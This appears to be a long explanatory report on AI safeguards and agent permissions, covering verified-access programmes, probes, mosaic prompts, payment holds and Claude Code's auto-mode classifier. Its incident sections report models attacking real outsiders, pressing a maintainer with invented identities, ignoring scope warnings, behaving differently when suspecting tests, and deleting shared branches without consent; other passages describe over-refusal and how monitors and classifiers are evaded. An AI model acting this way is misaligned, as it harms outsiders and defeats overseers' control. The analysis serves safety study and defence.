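A simplified version of the argument needs only averages. Let *q*(*x*) be the probability that the safeguard answers a request that comes with evidence *x*, and let *u* be the share of professionals' requests that it answers. Since an average cannot exceed the largest value that goes into it,

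max *q*(*x*) ≥ average of *q*(*x*) over professionals = *u*.

An attacker who copies the best evidence gets an answer at least as often as the average professional does.

Suppose 20% of professionals send a bare request, 50% add a letter of authorization, and 30% have a long defensive history. The safeguard answers these groups 20%, 60% and 95% of the time, so professionals overall get an answer 62.5% of the time. An attacker who fakes the history gets one 95% of the time. The developer could lower that to 62.5% without reducing overall help to professionals, but only by ignoring the evidence and answering everyone at the same rate. Using the evidence therefore makes the safeguard weaker against careful attackers, though it still stops careless ones.

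This minimum measures the help each attacker gets, so it doesn't depend on how common attackers are, unlike the minimum loss for a rule that depends on a hidden fact. It matters only when the answer is valuable to an attacker. If Ava's agent lists only the last four digits of each account number, she can still match payments to suppliers, but few criminals would buy the list.

### What a credential must do

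A developer can avoid the minimum by replacing open access with a credential requirement, such as proof that the user works for a security firm. According to Wu and colleagues, the credential must be hard to copy and must predict what its holder will do with the answer.

Suppose 80% of professionals hold a credential, and 2% of attackers can use one they stole, rented or earned. The table shows the smallest share of attackers' requests that the safeguard must answer to help a given share of professionals.

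| Professionals' requests answered | Attackers' requests answered, no credential | Attackers' requests answered, with credential |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 1% |
| 80% | 80% | 2% |
| 95% | 95% | 75.5% |

The last row is high because only 80% of professionals have a credential. To answer 95% of professionals, the safeguard must also answer three quarters of the requests that come without one, and nearly all attackers can send such requests.

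Wu and colleagues distinguish a credential that lowers the minimum from a stronger condition that removes it. In this example, removing the minimum requires that no one who will misuse the answer can ever use a credential, and that the developer is content to help only credential holders. Preventing forgery alone would not meet the first requirement, because a real virologist who intends to make a weapon could use a valid credential.

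### One response for everyone who might ask

Even without a credential from the user, a model can choose the response that works out best across everyone who might send the message. Anthropic's constitution recommends this, asking Claude to imagine 1,000 people sending the same words. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rules for model behavior, took a related approach. They told the assistant to assume good intentions by default but to withhold detailed, actionable steps for dangerous activities.

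A model usually has options between answering in full and refusing. Suppose a working exploit is worth $100 to a professional and does $1 million of damage if an attacker gets it. An explanation of the flaw and how to patch it is worth $60 to the professional and does $5,000 of damage, because the attacker still has to write the exploit. With these figures, the model should supply the exploit only if fewer than about one sender in 25,000 is an attacker. It should explain the flaw if the share is between that and about one in 84, and refuse if the share is higher.

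This approach keeps a model from refusing a harmless question just because some people who ask it are unpleasant. But the developer has to guess the share of attackers, who will send more requests once they learn the model answers. When the possible damage is very large, the best single response also turns away nearly every professional.

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a classifier diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Anthropic retrained the classifier in August and says this cut the diversions by about 85%. Fable 5 could then answer most questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork, but the classifier still diverted requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, so the model remained unusable for professional biology research. Better training could help the classifier distinguish a patient's lab results from molecular design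 because the text is different, but it could not help it distinguish a well-meaning virologist from a dangerous one, since both could send the same request.

Security work is restricted too. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) states that safeguards on its generally available models block most of it, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders face high refusal rates across the leading models.

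### Signals inside the model

*Probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, may detect information about a request that the model's answer doesn't reveal. They could help tell an attacker from a professional only when the two word their requests differently, because identical contexts produce identical activity.

Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested how well they do in that easier case. For five models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, Schwarz trained probes on broad collections of harmful and ordinary requests and set each probe's threshold to catch about 95% of the harmful ones. Schwarz then tested the probes, with the same thresholds and no retraining, on 70 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair were on the same topic and similar in form, but one asked for a harmful action and the other for legitimate work.

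| | Broad test requests | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one | 99.6% to 99.9% | 70.1% to 86.0% |
| Harmful requests caught | 94.4% to 97.8% | 94.3% to 100% |
| Harmless requests wrongly blocked | 0% to 1.2% | 68.6% to 98.6% |

For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe blocked 69 of the 70 legitimate requests. The probes' scores did reflect something about the requested action, since the harmful request scored higher than its partner in 83% to 93% of pairs. But legitimate requests on dangerous topics also scored far above ordinary harmless ones, so no single threshold worked well. Even when Schwarz chose new thresholds using matched pairs, the two error rates averaged 23% to 33%. Other kinds of classifier trained on the same broad data wrongly blocked at most 21% of the legitimate requests, but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful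 ones.

Training on matched pairs cut the average error sharply, to between 4% and 11% for the three models tested this way. After the same training, a classifier that used only the words of the request, with no access to the model's internals, ranked requests almost as well, so the difference must have been largely in the wording. An attacker could remove that difference by rewording the request, though the study did not test this. The requests were also synthetic, and Schwarz notes that the probes have no access to a user's real authorization.

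The probes are good at detecting requests about dangerous topics but poor at identifying the purpose of a request. This suggests using them to flag requests about those topics, then using another method to establish who is asking.

### Checking the person as well as the topic

In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) proposes that a classifier assign each of the model's outputs to a category, such as ordinary content or advanced virology. If the category is restricted, software checks whether the user has the required verification, such as a confirmed affiliation with a research institution. Everyday questions need no verification, and the system refuses clearly harmful requests from everyone. If the classifier is unsure, the model keeps answering and the system keeps extra records for later review.

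The classifier can be trained to recognize the topic because the topic is in the text. The user's affiliation isn't, so ordinary software looks it up. Wybitul also suggests building the classifier into the model by confining specialist knowledge to a small module, with a gate that shows when the model uses it. The system would check the user's credentials whenever the gate opened. This design is meant to catch things that the model understands but a small classifier outside it may miss. Nobody has shown that it works in a large model.

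OpenAI and Anthropic already run programmes of this kind for security work. OpenAI describes the conditions for its programme, Daybreak, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the conditions for Anthropic's.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main conditions | Work it is meant for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Review of identity and intended use; individuals also need a physical security key | Defence, such as analysing malware and checking patches |
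| Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval and stronger verification | Authorized break-in tests and exploit development |
| Anthropic's Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID for individuals or business verification for organisations, and a description of the work | Incident response, malware analysis and confirming flaws |
| Anthropic's Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Evidence of past security work, background checks and company-controlled devices | Authorized break-in tests and exploit development |
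| Anthropic's Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Review in depth with the US government | Tests of critical systems such as power grids |

Approval can greatly change what a user gets. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models completed advanced security requests, such as bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with ordinary access and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Blue access switched off the filters around the model, but a credential that software checks outside a model cannot by itself change how the model behaves. OpenAI had to train another model to remove the refusals Sol had learned in training.

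The 95.0% figure measures how willing the model is to help, not how well the programme keeps attackers out. There is some evidence that the help is valuable. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and reported them to Google.

Both programmes verify the user more thoroughly than the task. OpenAI permits tests only on systems that the customer owns or has explicit permission to test, and Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Both companies rely on the customer's word that this permission exists. They could rely on it less by asking for a signed statement from the system's owner that names the target.

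Similar programmes exist for biology. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks organisations to describe themselves and their proposed uses. A more specialised model, GPT-Rosalind, is open only to eligible institutions doing legitimate research, according to OpenAI's *Request access*. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says the company offers that model, its most capable for security and biology, only to organisations it has vetted.

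### Harm assembled from harmless answers

An attacker can also avoid sending any suspicious request. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, describe *mosaic prompts*, in which an attacker splits a forbidden task into permitted pieces and asks for each in a separate conversation. Their example is ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. Its individual functions look benign, since backup software also finds and encrypts files. In Wybitul's biology example, someone who wants to help a virus escape the immune system asks instead which features of its surface are recognised by human antibodies.

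A safeguard could judge each of these conversations correctly and still miss the harm, because the deciding fact is how the answers fit together. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that filtering cannot guarantee safety without severely restricting a model's usefulness. But the attack requires someone who knows which pieces to ask for and how to combine them, so it helps a beginner less than a complete answer would.

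In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) compare the problem to one in privacy research, where many harmless-looking statistics can together expose one person's record. Privacy researchers responded with *differential privacy*, which adds controlled random noise so that no individual's data changes the results much. Glukhov and colleagues hope for a similar shift in AI safety, towards limiting how much a model's answers reveal in total. Noise may be harder to use here, because a slightly inaccurate average is still useful but a program with random errors usually isn't.

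A more direct remedy is to keep records across conversations. If Ava asks for one supplier's account number each morning, no single request looks odd, but a program can count the different suppliers she has asked about this month and stop her at a limit. This works even if nobody knows her motives. It fails if she can open new user accounts or share the task with colleagues, so the firm must know which accounts belong to whom.

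### Privacy, exclusion and abuse

These records are one reason people object to verified access. Anthropic may ask an applicant for a live selfie as well as an identity document, and it requires most participants to let it retain their data so it can watch for misuse. A security team's conversations may describe flaws its employer has not yet fixed, which makes the stored data attractive to thieves. Wybitul would limit the intrusion by requiring verification only for high-risk topics and leaving it to third parties that already check identities. Anthropic is also developing a way for eligible organisations to keep the data in cloud systems they control.

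Verification also excludes independent researchers, who cannot apply for the higher tiers of either programme, however skilled they are. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools. One response is to widen access. A small testing firm without formal accreditation can qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access if it has two certified testers, has been in business for at least a year and meets other requirements. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, OpenAI commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services, but the money doesn't help a capable researcher who has no organisation.

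Governments can also exclude people from using a model. *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Anthropic took two models offline in June 2026 to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. A good credential is hard to fake and predicts what its holder will do with an answer. Nationality is fairly hard to fake, but it is a weak predictor of what someone will do.

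Attackers will also try to borrow or steal access. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors* describes covert accounts that used US proxies to evade identification. A physical security key makes it much harder to use a stolen password from another country, and both companies forbid customers from passing access to others without approval. Neither measure stops an approved user from asking questions for a stranger who pays.

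The hardest case is a qualified person with bad aims. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, September 2026) reports that Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have changed how the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, spreads and evades the immune system. Scientists who write grant applications may well have the affiliations that an access programme looks for. Anthropic therefore forbids some activities, such as extortion and the mass destruction of data, in every security tier, and can withdraw access from anyone who breaks its rules.

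Knowing who someone is also lets others hold them responsible afterwards. If Ava sells the account numbers, her firm can trace the request to her, dismiss her and go to the police, and that prospect may deter her. It is less likely to deter someone who expects to be out of reach by then, or who works for a government that approves.

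## Real-world consequences: what an action will do once taken

Even when a firm knows that Ava made a request and trusts her reasons, it may not know what will happen when the agent carries out the request. The effects depend on the agent's surroundings and on later events, and the agent's context may describe neither.

| What the agent may be unable to tell | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
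| Whether the target is real | The transfer tool may connect to the bank or to a practice copy | The firm's own settings |
| Whether other people share it | An email address may reach one clerk or 400 suppliers | A lookup of the address list |
| Whether the firm can undo the action | A deleted folder may or may not have a backup | A query to the backup system |
| What other people will do next | A fraudster may withdraw the money before a bank freezes it | Nothing, until it happens |

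Software can look up the first three facts before the agent acts. For the last, the firm can only limit the damage or leave itself time to react.

### Checks at three different times

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that no single check can make an agent safe, because the facts it would need become available at different times. Before the agent observes anything, software can compare the agent's plan with the user's instructions, authority and rules. Once sensors have reported current conditions, software can check whether the agent should act under them. It can check whether events are staying within safe limits only while the action is under way.

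In one example, a caregiver sends a robot to check on residents in three rooms. A check of the plan rejects visits during rest hours. A check of current conditions blocks one room because a clinical procedure is under way there. A monitor stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor, an event nobody could have predicted from the plan.

If the three checks hold with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, all three hold with probability at least *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ − 2, even if their failures are related. With probabilities of 99%, 99% and 90%, the system is safe at least 88% of the time. It cannot be safe more than 90% of the time, even if the first two checks never fail.

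The argument is stronger on timing than on the number of checks. Bensalem and colleagues claim that a design with fewer than three separate stages must either miss one kind of safety or rebuild the three stages inside a single component. A single payment program that runs checks at three moments would therefore meet their requirement. The order of the checks is also less strict for payments than for robots. The director may lower Ava's limit after the agent has made its plan, so the program must check Ava's authority again just before it sends the money. It can also check the supplier register and whether the bank connection is live then.

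The last stage causes more trouble. A monitor can stop a robot halfway down a corridor, but it can't interrupt an instant bank transfer. Unless the firm builds in a delay, anything it learns after the order comes too late to stop the transfer.

Bensalem and colleagues leave some practical problems unsolved. Ordinary statistical methods can't be used to estimate the three probabilities, because each step of an agent's run depends on earlier steps. A firm would also have to measure the probabilities again whenever it changed the model.

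### Evidence that is absent and evidence that is disregarded

An agent can do harm because its context lacks the deciding fact, or because the evidence is there but does not change what the agent does. Training can change how a model uses the evidence in its context, but it cannot supply a fact that is missing from it.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases where it is hard to tell which of these happened. Testers had asked Claude models to find information hidden on a fictional company's computers. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. None of the instructions listed which systems were part of the exercise.

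| Model | Effect on outsiders | How the model's reasoning described the target |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that 15 outside machines installed, and entered a real company's database | Simulated |
| An internal research model | Broke into another organisation's system, then stopped | Simulated, until it recognized a real company's name |
| Opus 4.7 | Copied a real company's user data and deleted an account | Real, but part of the exercise |
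| An early version of Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside system and read one person's details | Part of the exercise |

In July, Anthropic explained the attacks it then knew of by saying that the models appeared to believe their targets were simulated. On that account, the models lacked the deciding fact, and their instructions had given them a false statement instead. Anthropic withdrew this explanation in September, saying it should not have drawn such strong conclusions from what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

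Researchers compared Mythos 5 with fresh copies of the same model by showing the copies each tool result from the incident on its own. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly made that judgment in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions. The comparison is inconclusive because the copies had not read the instruction that there was no internet access. Someone who has read that everything is simulated has some reason to interpret the same result differently.

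### What happened when researchers changed the evidence

A better test is to change the evidence and see whether the model's actions change. Using a method called *resampling*, Anthropic's researchers cut each transcript shortly before a harmful step, edited what the model had just read, and let it continue many times. Another model then judged whether each continuation took the harmful step.

| Model | What the researchers added | Continuations that went ahead |
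|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the target was real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the target was on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A registration record for a business several years old | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the user prohibiting access | 0% |

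For Mythos 5, signs that the target was real raised the share of continuations that acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead just as often. The evidence appeared in the model's reasoning, and the model disregarded it. Only the plain statement stopped it, and even then, in 22% of continuations, the model looked for a simulated place to publish the software instead.

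Opus 4.7 was missing a different fact, which was whether it had authorization. When researchers questioned it during the attack, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it was authorized to act. More proof that the company was real therefore made no difference, but signs that the model lacked authorization cut the attacks sharply. After the notice, nearly all the remaining contact was reading pages or user data, and attempts to change something, probe the system or get past its login fell from 21% to 2%. A list of permitted systems in the original instructions might have prevented this incident.

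The position of a warning mattered too. Researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. It stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. These runs lasted 10 to 34 hours, so a limit that appears only in the opening instructions could have much less effect later in the run.

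The internal research model had stopped by itself, but this was partly luck, since replays from the same point stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. When researchers gave it a command for abandoning a broken exercise without penalty, it used the command in every replay that began where its original target had shut down. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to quit eight times, but a fault in the testing software kept it running. A working way to quit takes little work to build and might have ended both incidents early.

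Resampling has weaknesses. The edited surroundings are imperfect copies. Each replay also begins with a transcript in which the model has often already misbehaved, and this may encourage it to keep misbehaving.

### The UK test and its replay

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a security exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately left internet access on so agents could download tools, and nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

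In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases the outcome had depended narrowly on human vigilance. General security monitoring caught the incident through unusual network traffic, and nobody had set up a monitor for the exercise itself.

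In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident with simulated tools, starting from the summary that had replaced the model's long context just before it submitted the code. They removed wording that described real people as simulated, then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.

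With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even with all 16, it continued in all 25 replays (preparing for an attack counted as continuing). When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25. With so few replays, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

Five of the six other models compared also often continued in situations where they answered that doing so would cause harm. The sixth, Opus 5.5, never attacked. The finding depends partly on the wording of the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in just three models, including Mythos 5.

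### Do newer models do better?

Both organisations also built new simulated exercises to find out how common this behaviour is. The table shows the models that appear in both.

| Model | Anthropic: at least one severely harmful action | AISI: tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |

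The rates differ partly because Anthropic counted more kinds of action, such as faking an identity, and used an automated tester that tried to provoke misbehaviour. Mythos 5 did worst in both exercises. AISI's exercise also included OpenAI models. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver harmful code in 32% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7% and GPT-5.5 in none.

These exercises can't show how models would act if the target were real. In every harmful run that Anthropic reviewed, the model's reasoning correctly described something about the situation as fake. Newer Claude models also suspected far more often that AISI was testing their alignment (whether they behave as intended). Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from recognizing the test.

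Other results also suggest that training changes how models treat such evidence. Anthropic took a half-trained version of Mythos 5 and trained it further with more exercises on respecting boundaries, such as impossible tasks where the right response was to give up. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, this version averaged about 2.8 and the released Mythos 5 about 4.1. Anthropic had left some of these exercises out of the released model's training, partly because staff found the model more usable without them, and now considers that a mistake.

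Training can also teach a model to act recklessly. Many training exercises use mock websites, where guessing someone's password hurts nobody, so graders who cannot see real outcomes have no damage to penalize. In about 0.025% of training episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest actions by noting that its surroundings were simulated.

### Isolation

Isolating the exercises from the internet would have protected outsiders whatever the models concluded about their surroundings. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have occurred if the exercises had been isolated as intended. AISI (2026) now says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

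Monitors that read a model's reasoning don't offer the same protection. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. It flagged about half when it reviewed the transcripts without the reasoning. Claude Code's approval classifier, which judges each action before it runs, would have blocked two of the three incidents Anthropic tested it on.

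Isolation works only if people set it up correctly. Ava's firm can test its agent on a practice bank from a machine that has no bank password and no route to the real bank. Before each session, a small program can try to reach an outside address and cancel the session if it gets through. If the agent needs an outside service, the firm can open a connection to that service alone. AISI is building network controls of this kind into its security exercises.

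The firm can also choose rules that don't depend on whether the surroundings are real. "Never attack a real company" is hard to follow inside a good simulation, because the simulation is designed to look real. With "Touch only the systems on this list," the model can check the list, and a network filter can enforce it.

### Dry runs and staged release

An agent that pays suppliers eventually has to make real payments, so the firm needs ways to reveal a payment's effects in advance or limit them. In a *dry run*, software works out the effects of an action without carrying it out. The payment program could report that a batch contains 12 payments totalling $30,000, that one account has never received money from the firm, and that one invoice number appears among past payments. A rule could then hold the batch until someone has checked the repeated invoice number.

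A dry run shows only the effects that the software can calculate. It would not show, for example, that packaging never arrived. Conditions may also change before the real run, so the program should repeat its checks and then execute exactly the batch it previewed.

*Staged release* starts with a small part of the job. Suppose the agent has misread the currency on all 12 invoices. If it pays one and waits for a clerk to compare the payment with the invoice, the firm makes one wrong payment instead of 12. This works for errors that repeat, but a single false invoice in the last batch would still get through.

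### A 24-hour hold on new accounts

Suppose the packaging supplier's new account is already in the register because a hurried clerk accepted the emailed notice without phoning. The finance director has approved the $18,400, so the payment passes every check. If the bank sends it at once, the firm may learn of the fraud only weeks later, when the real supplier asks for its money.

With a 24-hour hold, the payment program accepts the agent's request on Monday at 10 a.m. but sends nothing to the bank until Tuesday at 10 a.m. Meanwhile, a second clerk phones the supplier on a number the firm had before the notice arrived. If the supplier has not changed banks, the clerk cancels the payment and the firm keeps its $18,400. The agent makes the same error with or without the hold, but with the hold the firm can still correct it without help from a bank.

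To see whether the hold is worth its cost, suppose one in 100 payments to new accounts is fraudulent, each payment is $18,400, and the firm never recovers stolen money. Without a hold, the average loss per payment is

0.01 × $18,400 = $184.

If the second clerk catches 90% of the frauds within 24 hours, the average loss falls to 0.01 × 0.10 × $18,400 = $18.40 per payment. The call costs $3 in staff time, and late fees and annoyed suppliers cost perhaps another $2 per payment on average. That brings the total to $23.40, so the hold saves about $160 per payment. The table compares this hold with holds of other lengths, using invented figures for how many frauds the firm catches.

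| Length of hold | Frauds caught in time | Average fraud loss | Calls and lateness | Total per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $184.00 | $0 | $184.00 |
| 4 hours | 60% | $73.60 | $3.50 | $77.10 |
| 24 hours | 90% | $18.40 | $5.00 | $23.40 |
| 72 hours | 94% | $11.04 | $18.00 | $29.04 |

With these figures, the 24-hour hold is the best of the four, because the longer hold catches few more frauds and makes many more payments late. The 24-hour hold is worthwhile for an $18,400 payment if more than about one in 3,300 is fraudulent. If one in 100 is fraudulent, it is worthwhile for payments above about $560, so the firm could release smaller ones immediately.

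Assuming that stolen money never comes back exaggerates the benefit of a hold. In the cases that the FBI's recovery team handled in 2025, banks froze 61% of the money. If Ava's firm always recovered that share, the average cost would be about $72 without a hold and $12 with one. But many victims notice too late for a freeze, so a hold probably saves between $60 and $160 on average.

The delay helps only if it brings in new information. If nobody phones, the firm loses as much to fraud as before and also pays late. Fraudsters who know about the hold may send their notices on a Friday afternoon, so the 24 hours should include only working time.

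### Spending caps and undo

The calculation above uses averages, and a single week can be much worse. Suppose ten false account changes reach the register together while the second clerk is on holiday. The hold catches none of them, and the firm loses $184,000. A cap of $20,000 a week on payments to accounts less than a month old would let only one of the ten through. The cap works without anyone recognizing a fraud, but it will also delay payments to honest suppliers who change banks in a busy week.

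How much the firm needs these measures depends on what it can reverse afterwards.

| Action | Can the firm reverse it? | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong edit to the supplier register | Yes, from a saved version | Saved versions that the agent can't delete |
| Double payment to a regular supplier | Usually, by a refund or credit | A search for duplicates before payment |
| Payment to a fraudster | Only if a bank freezes the money in time | A hold, a phone call and a cap |
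| Confidential file emailed to an outsider | No | A delay before sending, or approval beforehand |

Undoing an action may also reverse less than it appears to. Restoring an old version of the register corrects the account number but doesn't bring back payments that the agent sent while the number was wrong. The firm should check which payments used the wrong entry and cancel any that are still on hold.

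## Approving actions when permission is unclear

Checks outside the model work best when a firm has stated in advance what it permits, but firms often haven't. In a case from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), a programmer told an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program's code, and it may exist on the programmer's own computer, on a server shared with colleagues (a remote branch), or on both. The agent listed the remote branches and issued a command to delete those whose names matched a pattern, though the programmer may have meant only the local ones. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *overeager actions* for steps like this, which go beyond a harmless request, and treats them as a problem of authorization rather than skill.

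Ava's agent can face the same difficulty when she writes, "Settle up with the cleaning company." The firm's records show two $4,000 invoices, one due this week and one due next month, and a $600 charge that a clerk has disputed. All three are within Ava's limit, and the company's account is in the register, so the payment program would allow them all. Whether the agent may pay next month's invoice and the disputed charge depends on what Ava meant.

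### What each kind of check receives

A firm can leave such decisions to a fixed rule, a person or a learned classifier.

| Check | What it receives | What it may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | The tool's name and the text of the command | What the user asked for |
| Person at a prompt | The prompt, plus what the person remembers and intended | Details the prompt leaves out, and the attention to read it |
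| Learned classifier | Whatever part of the conversation the developers pass to it | Anything the user meant but didn't write |

A fixed rule can block every command that deletes a remote branch, but it can't determine which branches the programmer meant. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares the security rules developers write for Claude Code in ordinary language with its built-in controls. By an automated count, only about 7% of the rules on authorization or approval had a matching control. That figure is probably too high, because the count often included rules that a control covered only in part.

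People also write rules that are too loose. By June 2026, about half the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a permission prompt, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python to run, and such a program can do almost anything.

### How auto mode decides

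Auto mode replaces most of Claude Code's approval prompts with a classifier. Anthropic describes three tiers:

- Tools that can't change anything, such as those that read or search files, run without review. So do commands that the user has specifically allowed.
- Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, because developers can inspect and reverse them with version-control software.
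- Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and the launch of helper agents.

The classifier's first stage outputs only yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it would block the action, a second stage reviews the same input and reasons before deciding. In both stages, the user's request sets what the agent may do, and anything the agent chooses for itself lacks permission until the user says otherwise. For example, both stages treat "Can we fix this?" as a question, not an order.

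When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks a person to decide.

### Why the classifier doesn't see the agent's reasons

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's prose, because an agent could write a persuasive but false justification, such as a claim that the user had implicitly approved the action. It also removes tool results, because attackers plant instructions in them. A separate program scans those results before the agent reads them.

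A classifier that sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls can't check where the agent got its information. Suppose a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123. The classifier can't tell whether the agent found that ID in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. In one incident that influenced auto mode's design, an agent picked the job with the closest matching name, which could have belonged to someone else. With Ava's request, the classifier would see her sentence and three payment calls, but not the entry showing that a clerk disputes the $600.

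When Anthropic also gave the classifier the agent's prose and the tool results, it became worse at catching overeager actions, perhaps because a shorter transcript is easier to read. When given only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

### Danger is easier to recognize than consent

In Anthropic's March tests, auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions. The first stage alone would have missed 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones, so adding the second stage increased misses but greatly reduced how often ordinary actions were blocked. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged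 it later, so they exclude overeager actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger, for example that a command would delete something, but mistook something the user had said for consent. When one user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to the code), the classifier treated this as permission to force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. In other cases, it treated the user's earlier approval of one similar action as consent. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions to fix this but found no change that helped more than it hurt.

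A better classifier can learn that "clean up the PR" rarely means "force-push", but not whether this user, today, would have said yes.

### When one agent instructs another

Consent is harder to trace when an agent delegates part of its work. The helper agent receives its task where a user's message would normally go, so a classifier that monitors only the helper treats the first agent's instructions as the user's. Suppose Ava's agent interprets "settle up" broadly and tells a helper to pay every open item from the cleaning company. The helper's instructions explicitly cover the disputed $600, although Ava never mentioned it.

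An experiment in *Ajar* (2026) suggests that auto mode's verdicts depend heavily on whether an instruction appears in the user's message. To test those verdicts, the researchers used the agent's system prompt to tell it to make particular tool calls. When they put the same instructions in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call they presented. That is reasonable if a person wrote the message, but an agent that can write there can consent on the user's behalf.

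Claude Code therefore runs its classifier when it delegates a task, while the classifier can still compare the task with what the user said. It runs the classifier again when the helper returns, since hostile text may have misled the helper in the meantime. This second check can only add a warning, because the helper has already acted. Other remedies are to pass Ava's original words along with the task, or to give the helper a capability that covers only the first invoice.

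### How carefully people read prompts

Users can supply the missing fact about consent when they answer a permission prompt, but only if they pay attention. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, since most prompts are for harmless commands.

In an August 2026 experiment that directly tested attention, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. During each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

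| | Dangerous commands stopped |
|---|---|
| Testers | 143 of 1,053 (13.6%) |
| Auto mode, on the same commands | 937 of 1,053 (89%) |
| Auto mode only | 800 |
| Testers only | 6 |

Testers stopped about 17% of the commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making auto mode the default. The design also favoured the classifier in some ways, since the testers worked in a practice environment with none of their own projects at risk and might have read more carefully at work. More importantly, the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas most of the misses Anthropic examined in March concerned consent. The study is good evidence that routine prompts are a weak defence against obvious damage, but it provides little evidence about whether people or the classifier would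 better judge if "clean up the branches" includes the remote ones.

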